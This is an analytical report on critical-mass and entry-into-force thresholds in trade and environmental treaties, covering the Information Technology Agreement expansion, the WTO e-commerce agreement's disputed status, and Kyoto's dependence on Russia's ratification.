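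That conclusion goes too far. Negotiators set a high threshold mainly to limit free riding, whereas the two-thirds figure marks the point at which acting together starts to increase participants' imports. A government could get this benefit at 70 per cent and still refuse to cut its tariffs because a rival with 20 per cent of the market had stayed out. Chochua and Iodice caution that their figure is not a legal or welfare benchmark.

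The figure is also uncertain because it is one estimate divided by another, and the paper gives no margin of error for the result. Much of the variation in the size of the group comes from the ten products described in words, which the trade data are too coarse to isolate. For example, a country that removed tariffs only on polishing pads may appear to have removed them on a whole category of technical textiles.

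The 2 per cent that they attribute to coordination is what remains after they account for tariffs and ceilings, so it could include the effects of other things that increased participants' imports of these products after 2015, such as simpler customs procedures. They argue that governments chose the products by consensus and not through bargaining between particular countries, which would make the comparison fairer. But the long disputes over LCD panels and the package of concessions in July 2015 suggest that governments bargained a good deal.

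Several checks support their main result. It hardly changes when they leave out the United States and China, whose trade war began in 2018, or the six participants that proposed the expansion. Leaving out India makes little difference either. However, about 30 per cent of outsiders' tariff figures are missing, compared with 2 or 3 per cent of participants', which weakens the comparison between the two groups.

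In a separate simulation, Chochua and Iodice estimate that the expansion lowered participants' import prices for the covered products by 1.4 percentage points on average, and by about 2 points in 2019. Prices for outsiders fell by only 0.04 points. In their conclusion, they attribute the whole reduction to coordination, but the simulation also includes the direct effect of lower tariffs. The simulation holds each country's production and spending constant, so it can't show whether new factories opened or old ones closed.

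The simulation suggests that outsiders gained almost nothing as buyers, because they kept their own tariffs. Their main benefit from free riding would be higher exports to the participants, which the study does not estimate.

By the study's figures, participants bought 82 or 83 per cent of world imports of the covered products, whereas the WTO put their share of trade at approximately 90 per cent. The difference may arise because fewer countries export these products than import them, or because the two calculations treat trade within the EU differently. Participants would have missed a threshold of 90 per cent of imports if they had used Chochua and Iodice's data.

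According to Chochua and Iodice, a 2018 study of the original ITA by Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn, *Peeling away the layers*, found that removing a tariff completely increased trade more than the effect of a partial cut would suggest, possibly because a zero tariff saves importers some paperwork as well as money. Chochua and Iodice looked for the same extra effect in the later expansion and found none. They suggest that the effect in the earlier study may have come from lower tariff ceilings rather than zero tariffs, or that customs paperwork has become less burdensome since the 1990s.

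Claims about productivity are weaker. Conconi and Howse cite research by Robert Feenstra and colleagues as a sign that lower technology tariffs made productivity grow faster. But according to their footnote, the research found that lower tariffs and cheaper imports explain part of the *apparent* acceleration in American productivity after 1995. Some of that acceleration may therefore have come from how productivity was measured.

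### India's complaint

India joined the ITA in 1997, but its commerce ministry has since said that the agreement almost wiped out the Indian electronics industry and that China was the real winner. India stayed out of the expansion because it wanted to build up its manufacturers before exposing them to more foreign competition.

India gave up the option of protecting local computer makers with tariffs, and imports took much of the market. But China accepted the same zero tariffs when it joined the ITA in 2003, and its electronics industry grew faster than any other country's, so the loss of tariffs alone cannot explain India's experience. Poor infrastructure and the cost of doing business probably mattered too, and free trade may have made these weaknesses more damaging.

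The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation claims the opposite, that countries outside the ITA lost trade and growth and failed to build their own technology industries. Mexico fits this argument poorly because it stayed out of the ITA but became a large exporter of electronics, helped by its free trade agreement with the United States and Canada. Both claims rely on comparisons between countries that differed in many other ways.

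India's commitments under the original agreement still apply. When India introduced tariffs on mobile phones and other equipment, the EU, Japan and Taiwan brought cases against it. In April 2023 WTO panels ruled that India had exceeded the tariff limits in its schedule. India appealed against rulings in these cases, but the WTO's Appellate Body had no members left to hear an appeal.

### The agreements in late 2026

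By November 2026 the original ITA had 84 members and the expansion had 56, only three more than in 2015. Viet Nam asked to join the expansion earlier in the year, and Panama did so on 26 October, according to the WTO's *Panama submits request to join Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement* (2026). Both countries can already export the 201 products it covers to participants duty-free. Panama's ambassador told members that more open and predictable trade in technology would send a positive signal to investors.

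Some industry groups want a third agreement. In *Delivering on digital trade at MC14* (2026), they urge governments to add newer technologies and recruit more members. But at their meeting on 19 November, participants were still discussing how to classify some products that the original 1996 agreement described in words. They hoped to settle the easier ones soon and planned to have technical experts look at the rest.

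At the same meeting, several participants complained again that Egypt charges an extra 10 per cent on imported mobile phones, which appears to break its commitments. Egypt replied that its authorities were still consulting one another.

American tariffs on semiconductors are a much bigger problem for the agreement. In 2018 the United States imposed extra tariffs on many Chinese products, including chips. A WTO panel ruled in 2020 that the tariffs it examined violated both the MFN rule and the tariff limits in the American schedule. The United States appealed, although the Appellate Body no longer had enough members to decide the case. In January 2026 President Trump ordered a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced computing chips, citing national security.

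The United States has bound its tariffs on semiconductors at zero, so it needs an exception to charge 25 per cent lawfully. Article XXI of the GATT allows governments to protect their essential security interests in some circumstances. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself when this exception applies. WTO panels rejected that view in 2022 in cases about American steel and aluminium tariffs, but the United States did not accept the rulings.

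China's clause from Nairobi applies when the participants' share of trade falls, so a country that restores its tariffs without leaving the agreement does not trigger it. That country remains a participant, and all its trade still counts towards critical mass.

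## 2017–2026: The electronic commerce agreement and the dispute over its status

Sixty-seven WTO members have agreed on common rules for electronic commerce, which will take effect once 45 members accept them. The participants wanted the rules in Annex 4, with the WTO's other closed agreements, but could not get the required consensus. In March 2026 they decided to go ahead with a separate treaty. Governments have argued ever since about how far WTO officials may help run it.

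### Negotiating without a mandate

WTO members met in Buenos Aires in December 2017 but could not agree to open any major new negotiation. Several groups of members then announced their own talks, on subjects including electronic commerce, investment facilitation and the regulation of services. Trade officials call these talks Joint Statement Initiatives because a group of members opens them with a joint declaration, without a mandate from the whole membership.

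The e-commerce group began with 71 WTO members. In January 2019, 77 confirmed that they would negotiate, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2026). Australia, Japan and Singapore coordinated the talks, which any WTO member could join. The group had grown to 91 by the time negotiators finished on 26 July 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Agreement between 91 WTO members on new rules for e-commerce*.

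The participants wanted different things. China mainly wanted rules that would help sell ordinary goods through online platforms, according to *E-Commerce Takes Centre Stage at World Trade Organization in Run-up to MC13*, an article from IISD, a Canadian research institute. China and the European Union both wanted to keep room for their own policies on security and privacy, and developing countries asked for extra time and practical help. Some governments proposed new market access commitments for goods and services, but negotiators dropped the idea because too few others supported it.

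They also dropped two proposed rules that mattered a great deal to technology companies. One would have limited governments' power to stop companies from moving data abroad, and the other would have stopped governments from demanding to see a program's source code before allowing its sale. The United States had promoted both, but it withdrew its support in October 2023 because it wanted more freedom to regulate technology companies at home. Kanth (2026), who covers the WTO for the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of these talks, writes that the Biden administration diluted the text by removing the two rules. China and the EU were so cautious, though, that both rules might have ended up much weaker even with American support.

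In December 2024, 71 members endorsed the finished text, about 20 fewer than had taken part in the talks. The United States was not among them, although the first Trump administration had pressed for the negotiation in 2017.

Kanth lists the agreement's exceptions for security and personal data among the American objections. Article 23 adopts the WTO's existing security exceptions unchanged. The United States rejects WTO panels' reading of the GATT exception, so it had reason to want different wording. Article 25 lets parties restrict transfers of personal data abroad if their laws provide some general way to make them. The agreement contains no rule on data flows, so this exception has little effect now, but it would already be in place if the parties added one.

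They may well try. Article 35 allows them to reopen issues left over from an earlier draft.

### What the parties have to do

The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) includes the agreement's full text as an attachment. Many of the agreement's obligations concern paperwork. A party may not reject a contract, signature or invoice solely because it is electronic, unless its own laws provide otherwise. Customs authorities must put their forms online and accept them electronically, except where this would make customs procedures less effective.

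Parties must also have laws against misleading online selling and a legal framework for protecting personal data. To reduce spam, they can require senders to offer an opt-out or get the recipient's consent, or they can use another method. An annex on telecommunications closely follows the regulatory principles of the 1997 telecommunications deal.

Some articles require almost nothing. On cybersecurity, parties only have to "endeavour" to cooperate and improve their defences. On internet access, they recognise the benefits of letting people use the lawful services of their choice, but they do not have to adopt any measures.

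Because the agreement has so many exceptions, a country with fairly modern laws may have to change very little. This makes the agreement easier to join but its benefits harder to predict. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a press release by the Australian, Japanese and Singaporean governments, cites an estimate that the agreement would add $8.7 trillion to world GDP by 2040 if every WTO member applied it. Economists made the estimate before any government had applied the agreement, and it assumes that the United States and India will join.

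Under Article 11, the strictest obligation, a party may not charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software, between its own people or companies and those of another party. It may still charge internal taxes.

When negotiators finished the text in 2024, this article added little, because WTO members had promised one another since 1998 not to charge such duties. But the promise was temporary, and members failed to renew it at a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The American ambassador, Barloon (2026), said in *WTO General Council Meeting* that 164 members had supported a compromise to extend the promise to the end of 2030 and that two had not.

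The promise had lapsed once before, in 1999, and members restored it two years later, according to Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce*. The latest lapse does not impose duties, but it leaves governments free to introduce them unless another agreement forbids it.

The lapse made Article 11 more valuable, though probably not to the United States. Barloon told other members that his country already had agreements with most of its major trading partners banning these duties. In May 2026 the United States and 18 other members also promised not to charge the duties on one another's transmissions.

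### How the services group avoided the veto

The group on services regulation reached agreement more easily. In December 2021 its 67 members, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed on rules for licensing service providers. Authorities have to publish their requirements, for example, and handle applications within a reasonable time. The members accounted for about 90 per cent of world trade in services.

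These rules concerned only services, so each participant could write them into its own services schedule. India and South Africa objected when participants submitted their new schedules for certification, but later lifted their objections. The first schedules took effect in February 2024.

As with other commitments in schedules, countries that do not take part benefit too. If Norland takes part and Westmark does not, a Westmark engineering firm applying for a licence in Norland still benefits from the new rules.

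The e-commerce group could not do the same with its whole agreement, because a services schedule cannot include rules on customs forms or on the validity of electronic contracts for goods. Participants could have moved some of the services provisions into their schedules, but that would have meant splitting a text they had negotiated as a package.

### A treaty with its own copy of the WTO's dispute rules

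In February 2025 and again that December, the participants asked the General Council to add their agreement to Annex 4. The Council did not reach consensus either time. Trade β Blog names India as the main opponent of adding new agreements to the annex.

On 28 March 2026, at the Yaoundé conference, the participants announced what they called interim arrangements to bring the agreement into force among themselves while they continued to seek its inclusion in Annex 4.

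The participants first had to replace the text's reliance on the WTO's dispute procedure, which parties could not use without consensus. They added an annex that copies the procedure into the treaty. A committee of the parties takes over the tasks of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, in which all WTO members sit.

The annex also covers appeals, which the WTO's Appellate Body cannot hear because it has no members. Three arbitrators will decide them, normally within 90 days, and their decision is final. The participants will draw the arbitrators from a pool that some WTO members already use for ordinary trade disputes.

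Suppose Norland and Sudland are both parties to the e-commerce agreement, and Norland starts charging a duty on software from Sudland. Sudland can ask for consultations and then for a panel. If it wins and Norland keeps the duty, Sudland can retaliate by suspending some of its obligations to Norland under the agreement. It cannot retaliate by raising its tariff on Norland's bicycles above the ceiling in its WTO schedule, because the copied rules apply only to this treaty. The threat of retaliation is therefore probably weaker than in an ordinary WTO dispute.

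If members ever add the agreement to Annex 4, the interim annex will lapse and the WTO's own procedure will replace it.

### Forty-five acceptances

Under Article 29, the agreement takes effect on the 30th day after the 45th acceptance, so the threshold is a count of acceptances rather than a share of trade. The DFAT press release puts the participants' share of global trade at about 70 per cent, but this figure has no legal effect. It covers all their trade, not electronic commerce specifically, and is well below the 80 or 90 per cent that governments usually want before they open their markets to outsiders.

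When the EU accepts, its acceptance will count as 27 under a footnote, one for each member state. The EU counted once under the revised procurement agreement, which also had a headcount threshold.

Some documents give the number of participants as 66 and others as 67, apparently because they count the EU differently. The declaration lists 39 governments besides the EU. Adding the 27 EU member states makes 66, and adding the EU itself, which is a separate WTO member, makes 67.

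Six more members support the text but had not joined the interim arrangements by June 2026, according to eTrade for all, a partnership led by the United Nations' trade and development body. The table shows how different groups would fare.

| Governments that accept | Acceptances counted | Does the agreement take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, China, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom | 31 | No |
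| EU and any 18 others | 45 | Yes |
| All 39 other participants, without the EU | 39 | No |
| The same 39 and the six other supporters, without the EU | 45 | Yes |

The five largest traders in the group could not start the agreement by themselves, but the EU could start it with 18 small countries such as Cabo Verde, Iceland and Mongolia. China's acceptance counts no more than any of theirs. The EU has almost as much power to hold up the agreement as a pivotal state has under a coverage threshold. Without the EU, every other supporter would have to accept for the agreement to start, unless new ones came forward.

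A threshold based on the number of parties suits this agreement reasonably well. Recognising electronic signatures helps a country's own businesses whatever other countries do, so such reforms may need no critical mass. The ban on duties is an exchange between countries, but parties promise it only to one another, so they have less reason to worry about free riding.

The declaration gives no reason for choosing 45, which is two thirds of 67, rounded up. The procurement agreement also required two thirds.

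The parties will apply the threshold only once. Any party can leave on 60 days' notice, and the treaty has no clause ending it if fewer than 45 remain.

### What outsiders receive

Article 3 gives non-parties neither rights nor obligations. The agreement is therefore closed in law, but non-parties will still benefit from parts of it.

Suppose Westmark has not joined, and a company there exports goods to Norland. Norland's customs service must accept the company's forms electronically, because the article requiring this does not limit the benefit to traders from other parties. The company saves as much time and money as a competitor from Sudland. But if Norland goes back to paper, only another party can bring a case under the agreement.

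Article 11 bars Norland from charging a duty when a customer downloads a game from a company in Sudland, but not when the game comes from a company in Westmark.

Westmark might still be able to rely on MFN treatment, because the parties' ordinary WTO obligations remain in force. If the download counts as a good or a service under WTO rules, Norland probably has to treat Westmark's game as favourably as Sudland's. WTO members have never agreed on how to classify such products, so Westmark could not be sure of winning.

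Outsiders may also observe the parties' committee if they give written notice. Joining is much easier than under the procurement agreement, because any WTO member can accept the text as it stands. An existing party can refuse to apply the agreement between itself and a newcomer, but this does not keep the newcomer out.

Developing countries can postpone obligations of their choice for up to five years, and can extend this by up to two more. Least-developed countries are also exempt from disputes under the agreement for their first seven years. These periods count from when each country joins, so later participants get as much time as the first.

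### India and Pakistan question the WTO's role

In the interim annex, the participants changed only the provisions on disputes. They kept several others written as if the agreement were part of the WTO. Under these, governments must send their acceptances to the WTO's Director-General, the WTO Secretariat must service the agreement, and the parties' committee must report to the General Council every year.

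India and Pakistan put these provisions on the General Council's agenda in July 2026. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan objected to the participants' plan to use WTO institutions without consulting other members, and feared that this would prejudice the talks on WTO reform. Pakistan had no problem with the substance of the agreement.

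India went through the text article by article in a paper that Kanth describes. Its main questions were:

- What gives the Director-General the power to act as depositary, or keeper of the acceptances, for an agreement outside Annex 4, and how did the participants obtain her consent?
- How can the Secretariat service the agreement, when WTO officials may not take instructions from an authority outside the organisation?
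- Is the parties' committee a WTO body, and if not, how can it work within the WTO?
- Does the whole arrangement fall under Article X, which requires consensus for additions to Annex 4?

The United States agreed with part of this criticism and told the meeting that the agreement "is *not* a WTO agreement". Its position is a little surprising, because it generally favours agreements among smaller groups. Barloon had said in May that any future negotiations at the WTO would be plurilateral. Before Yaoundé, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had proposed "interim plurilaterals", voluntary and temporary agreements that would not need full consensus.

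The American complaint is probably more about WTO officials than about plurilateral agreements. In its paper on WTO reform, the United States had accused the Secretariat of pursuing its own agenda regardless of members' views.

### The case for and against the Director-General

The participants have a strong legal case for making the treaty. The EU (2026) told the July meeting that nothing in WTO law prevents members from bringing an agreement into force before they add it to Annex 4. The treaty also takes no rights away from non-participants.

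The Director-General's role is more doubtful. Article XIV of the WTO's founding treaty makes her the depositary for that treaty and the agreements annexed to it. *The unravelling of the WTO's institutional sanctity* (Mohamadieh, 2026) argues that her powers as depositary go no further. International law allows the head of an organisation to act as depositary, but Mohamadieh argues that the organisation's own rules must permit it.

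The Secretariat draws the opposite conclusion from the same lack of an explicit rule. It points out that nothing in the WTO's founding treaty forbids the Director-General from holding acceptances for other agreements. It also cites United Nations practice and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main treaty about treaties.

Both readings are possible. Article XIV does not limit the Director-General to the agreements it mentions, but officials of an international organisation usually need authority to act, and the members who objected had not given her any for this.

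The participants could avoid the problem. Mohamadieh observes that they could have chosen one or more governments as depositary. If the Director-General had to give up the role, they would need to change the text but could keep the agreement.

Whether the Secretariat should service the agreement is a harder question, because all WTO members help pay for the Secretariat. Mohamadieh argues that the depositary role already uses its staff and money, since the Director-General needs its lawyers to prepare copies and give advice. Preparing copies must cost little, but a working agreement would need much more, including annual committee meetings and support for disputes.

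China's defence took some account of this concern. Its ambassador, Li (2026), said in *Interventions by Ambassador LI Yongjie at the General Council Meeting* that the Secretariat could provide "certain support" if the participants asked, but should first communicate with the membership. She added that nobody should be in doubt about the agreement's current status.

Singapore also defended the arrangements in July. Its trade minister, Grace Fu, had said in March that the agreement reinforced the WTO's "indispensable role" in world trade. Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala insisted that acting as depositary fully complied with international law, but urged the participants to settle their position with the other members.

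On 24 September, the coordinators circulated written replies to India's questions. The dispute continued, and the United States was still criticising the Director-General's role in October.

### Whether the arrangement weakens the consensus rule

Jane Kelsey, a trade law scholar in New Zealand, is more worried about the precedent. Kanth reports six objections that she raised after Yaoundé:

- If members can negotiate without a mandate and then treat the result as a WTO instrument, others will feel free to ignore WTO rules too.
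- If a group can extend the WTO's scope by acting outside the rules, the organisation has no boundaries.
- If the Director-General and the Secretariat can exceed their powers to help such a group, nothing effectively limits what they do.
- Members will have no reason to seek consensus under Article X:9, and agreements among some members will become the normal way to make rules.
- A group that can keep adding subjects to its agreement can make the whole membership's own negotiations on those subjects irrelevant.
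- The most powerful members will gain control over the WTO's direction, at the expense of developing countries.

Kelsey's point about Article X:9 is persuasive. The interim annex gives participants their own version of the dispute procedure, and other articles give them a committee and the Secretariat's help. If they can keep all this, they lose fairly little by staying outside Annex 4, so a veto there harms them much less.

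But the consensus rule was never meant to stop countries from making treaties with one another. India's veto still keeps the agreement out of WTO law, and the agreement cannot bind India or reduce its rights. The participants also continue to seek consensus, which would give them the WTO's full dispute procedure and end the argument about WTO officials.

Kelsey is right that the parties can add subjects, although they would need consensus to adopt an amendment. Once two thirds of the parties had accepted the amendment, it would generally bind only those that accepted it. An outsider would not have to follow the new rules, but might find that its main customers had already agreed to them.

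It is less clear that the agreement mainly serves the most powerful countries, since the United States is outside it and Benin, Burkina Faso, the Gambia and Laos are among the participants. The whole membership's work programme on e-commerce also lapsed for a different reason; according to Barloon, members could not agree at Yaoundé on the duty ban and the measures linked to it.

### India and the investment agreement

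The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which also came out of the 2017 initiatives, has almost twice as many participants as the electronic commerce agreement. It would require governments to publish their rules on foreign investment and simplify their procedures for approving it. At Yaoundé, India alone blocked its addition to Annex 4.

Ninety-four of the agreement's participants are developing economies, including 29 least-developed countries, according to a Borderlex report quoted in Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026). This is awkward for India, which presents itself as a defender of developing countries at the WTO.

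India would have no obligations under the agreement unless it joined. The EU says all members would benefit, whether or not they were parties, so Indian investors abroad should gain as well. India's objection therefore has more to do with how the WTO makes rules than with direct costs. Its commerce ministry said in March that members should first discuss legal safeguards for plurilateral agreements in general, as part of WTO reform.

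India published a paper with its ideas for such safeguards on 16 September 2026. It sets out guiding principles and leaves the safeguards themselves for later negotiation. A few days earlier, the BRICS, a group of 11 emerging economies that includes China, had held a summit in New Delhi. The summit's declaration recognised the importance of finding "appropriate pathways" for bringing plurilateral initiatives into WTO law.

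This is a change of tone, since India had repeated its firm opposition in a paper only nine months earlier. Experts disagree about whether India has softened its position or mainly wants to seem more conciliatory. It could still insist that members finish the whole reform package before it allows any agreement. General Council members planned to discuss the recent reform papers in November.

Support for safeguards extends well beyond India. In October the African, Caribbean and Pacific group proposed that plurilateral agreements "must concern issues within the WTO mandate", which is also one of India's arguments against the investment agreement. Many of the group's members take part in that agreement and, as Trade β Blog notes, presumably think it meets this condition. Members could therefore accept the principle but disagree about whether it rules out the investment agreement.

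### Ratification

At a meeting in June 2026, Singapore's ambassador, Tan Hung Seng, called mid-2027 an "ambitious but feasible" target for the 45 acceptances. Several participants described their progress towards ratification, and Chile said it would soon join the interim arrangements. Japan's ambassador outlined plans to help participants that lack the staff or expertise to apply the rules.

The timetable depends heavily on the EU. The European Commission sent the member states its ratification proposal on 13 July. They can approve it only after the European Parliament consents, and the Commission would then deposit the EU's acceptance in Geneva. Under the proposed decision, companies and individuals could not rely on the agreement directly in European courts, so enforcing it against the EU would be up to other governments.

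## 1987–2025: Coverage thresholds in treaties that limit harm

Governments have also set entry-into-force conditions for treaties that require restraint, such as cutting the use of ozone-destroying chemicals or ending nuclear tests. These treaties resemble a limit on AI more closely than tariff deals do. A country that cuts a tariff usually gives its own consumers cheaper goods, whereas one that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to other countries, including those that do nothing.

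### Five entry conditions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. To take effect, it needed at least eleven acceptances, from states representing at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of these chemicals in 1986 (UNEP, *Article 16*). The original text defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so exported chemicals counted towards the importing country's share (FCDO, 1990). The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date that Article 16 allowed.

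The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Before it could enter into force, 55 parties had to join, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Developing countries had no emission limits and counted only towards the number of parties, so China did not raise the emissions share when it joined in 2002.

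The Paris Agreement of 2015 combined the same two numbers but counted the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions. By 21 September 2016, 60 countries had joined, but they accounted for only about 47.5 per cent of emissions (United Nations, 2016). The European Union and some of its member states joined two weeks later, bringing the total to 74 parties and 58.82 per cent, according to the World Resources Institute's *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle*.

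No single country could have kept the Paris Agreement from reaching its threshold of 55 per cent of emissions. China and the United States together produced about 38 per cent of the emissions counted, so the others could have reached the threshold without either. Joining also demanded little, because each government sets its own emissions target under the agreement. The speed of ratification is therefore weak evidence of whether a threshold can get governments to accept demanding limits.

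The Hong Kong Convention, adopted in 2009, sets safety and environmental standards for breaking up old ships. IMO's *Recycling of ships and the Hong Kong Convention*, from the UN shipping agency, lists three conditions:

- At least 15 states had to join.
- Their merchant fleets had to make up at least 40 per cent of world tonnage.
- Their yards had to be able to recycle ships equal to at least 3 per cent of those fleets' tonnage.

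A state with many ships and no recycling yards makes the second condition easier to meet and the third harder, because it adds to the members' share of world tonnage but lowers recycling as a percentage of their fleets. Bangladesh, which has large recycling yards, and Liberia, which has one of the largest fleets, joined on the same day in June 2023. Bureau Veritas (2023), a ship inspection company, reported that this brought the total to 22 states, with 45.81 per cent of world tonnage and recycling equal to 3.31 per cent of their fleets. By these figures, the fleets totalled about 720 million tons and, without new yards, could have grown by only about 75 million tons before recycling fell below 3 per cent.

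The third condition was included because parties must send their ships to approved yards, and a treaty among shipping nations alone would have left them with too few. The Convention took effect on 26 June 2025, sixteen years after its adoption. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force* reported that it had 24 parties at that time, with 57.15 per cent of world tonnage.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 uses a list of states instead of a percentage. It can take effect only after all 44 states on the list have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 are not among them. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification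 in 2023.

India had announced before the treaty opened for signature that it would not sign, and it objected to being on the list, so the negotiators knew that their condition might never be met. They wanted to include every state that might be able to build a bomb, and rivals such as India and Pakistan were unlikely to accept a ban that bound only one of them. But the condition gave each of the 44 states, including those with no nuclear weapons, a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

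| Treaty | States required | Other condition | Time from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 | Two-thirds of 1986 world consumption | 1 year 3 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide | 7 years 2 months |
| Paris Agreement | 55 | 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 11 months |
| Hong Kong Convention | 15 | 40% of tonnage; recycling equal to 3% of the parties' fleets | 16 years |
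| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | – | Not in force after 30 years |

The test ban has had some influence anyway. Between 1999 and 2024, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion. The other nuclear powers observed their own moratoriums, which they could end without breaking a treaty in force.

### How Russia became pivotal to Kyoto

The Kyoto negotiators fixed each industrialised country's share in a table based on 1990 emissions. The United States had 36.1 per cent, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5 and Germany 7.4. The 55 per cent threshold allowed countries with up to 45 per cent to stay out, so at first no single country could block the treaty.

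In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which could take effect only if the industrialized countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Countries with up to 45 percent of those emissions could therefore stay out, and the United States alone had 36.1 percent. That left 8.9 points, and only Russia had a large enough share to block the treaty by itself. Australia's refusal the next year removed another 2.1 points, so Japan or Germany could also have blocked the treaty if they had not already accepted it.

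| Industrialised countries that stay out | Share of the rest | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.3% | Yes |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 53.2% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

The headcount condition was much easier to meet. Iceland became the 55th party in May 2002. Only three of the 55 parties (the Czech Republic, Romania and Iceland) had emissions that counted towards the emissions condition, and together they had 2.4 per cent. The EU's 15 members ratified eight days later and added about 24 percentage points.

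By 26 November 2003, 120 parties had joined, but their share was only 44.2 per cent, according to *Kyoto Protocol Status of Ratification* (2003). Even with Australia, the total would have fallen short of the threshold. Ukraine's ratification in April 2004 did not raise the total, because Ukraine had not reported its emissions in time for the 1997 table and so had no share. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, and the treaty took effect on 16 February 2005, according to the United Nations. UNFCCC's *Status of ratification of the Convention and its Kyoto Protocol* (2005) puts the total with Russia at 61.6 per cent.

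If the negotiators had chosen 65 per cent, the American refusal would have prevented the treaty from taking effect. Under the lower threshold, it could still take effect without its largest participant, but only if the second largest joined.

### What Russia obtained

Russia had little to lose by ratifying. Its limit equalled its 1990 emissions, but by 2000 it was emitting an estimated 30 per cent less because Soviet-era industry had collapsed. It could sell the unused allowance to other countries. President Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, warned that the limit would stop the economy from growing, but most economists disagreed. One group calculated that Russia would use only 86 per cent of its allowance even if its economy doubled by 2012.

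Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, conclude that Russia took so long to ratify because Putin wanted to be sure of the costs, and because he kept other governments unsure whether Russia would ratify so that he could get more from them.

Russia made its first gain after the American withdrawal at a conference in Marrakesh in November 2001. Countries could count some of the carbon absorbed by their forests towards their targets, up to a limit. UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) raised Russia's limit to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year, equal to 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 5 per cent of Russia's 1990 emissions. A footnote describes the change as the correction of an error. The Indian magazine Frontline (2001) reported instead that Russia had renegotiated and doubled its quota, and that Japan,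 Canada and Australia had also used the threat of not ratifying to weaken the rules.

Russia's larger reward was EU support for its bid to join the WTO. The EU had insisted that Russia first raise its low domestic energy prices to world levels. In April 2004, Carnegie Endowment (2004) described Kyoto as a valuable bargaining chip for Russia in these talks. On 21 May, the EU dropped the demand and backed Russia's membership, as AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reported. Putin told reporters the same day that the EU had "met us halfway" and that Russia would speed up ratification of Kyoto, according to DW.

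Putin denied that the two sides had struck a formal bargain. Henry and Sundstrom think he also wanted to look like a good partner to Europe, and they judge that trade and reputation mattered more to him than anything in the treaty itself. The American refusal had made Russia's consent indispensable, but it had also made Russia's spare allowances less valuable by removing the largest likely buyer. Estimates of what Russia could earn from them fell from $4 billion–$35 billion a year to $150 million–$2 billion.

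Other countries besides Russia received something extra. *The Kyoto Protocol*, a statistical study of the negotiations, found that European countries had offered most participants incentives such as EU membership.

The EU made concessions to secure Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol, which required no cut in Russia's emissions. Russia counted for 17.4 per cent of the total under the treaty's threshold because the figures were from 1990, before many of its factories closed. A more recent base year would have reduced Russia's bargaining power, but negotiators would then have had to agree on new figures while countries' emissions were changing.

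Like the Information Technology Agreement's test, Kyoto's applied only once. Canada withdrew with effect from December 2012, and the treaty stayed in force.

### When a threshold makes joining worthwhile

Economists call this kind of condition a minimum participation clause. The incentives resemble those in the tariff model, except that everyone worldwide shares the benefit. Suppose ten identical countries can each restrain themselves at a cost of 1. Each country that does so gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.3.

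Suppose each of ten countries can act to limit a harm, and a country that acts loses 1 unit but provides a benefit of 0.3 to every country, including itself. Acting then leaves a country 0.7 worse off than not acting, whatever the others do, so without a threshold nobody acts. If all ten acted, each would gain 3 and lose 1, leaving it 2 better off, so a threshold of ten gives them all a reason to join.

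As with tariffs, this works only if the others would really give up the treaty when one country refuses, and the economist Scott Barrett doubted that they would. In this example, nine countries would still gain 1.7 each by going ahead, and the tenth would gain 2.7 without acting. Only a group of four, whose members gain 0.2 each, would have no reason to continue after losing a member, because the remaining three would lose by acting. A treaty that depends on its members' own interests would therefore attract four of the ten countries.

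In a 1994 paper, Barrett concluded from this reasoning that large groups hold together mainly when they achieve little. If each country's restraint gave each of the others only 0.11, all ten would have to take part for anyone to gain. No group of nine would go ahead, so the treaty would be stable, but each country would gain only 0.1.

A written threshold may be more credible than Barrett's argument implies. To lower a signed treaty's threshold, governments must negotiate a new text and ratify again, which can take years. The Kyoto parties never lowered theirs, even though they remained below 55 per cent for more than two years after the EU joined.

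Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice asked why countries that might prefer to free ride would agree to a threshold. In their model, countries choose the threshold, then decide whether to join, then decide how much to emit. They found that all countries can support a threshold that only some of them will help to meet. In the example, a country that expects to be the one outsider would like a threshold of nine, because it gets 2.7 if the treaty succeeds and nothing if it fails. The nine participants get 1.7 each, which is also better than nothing.

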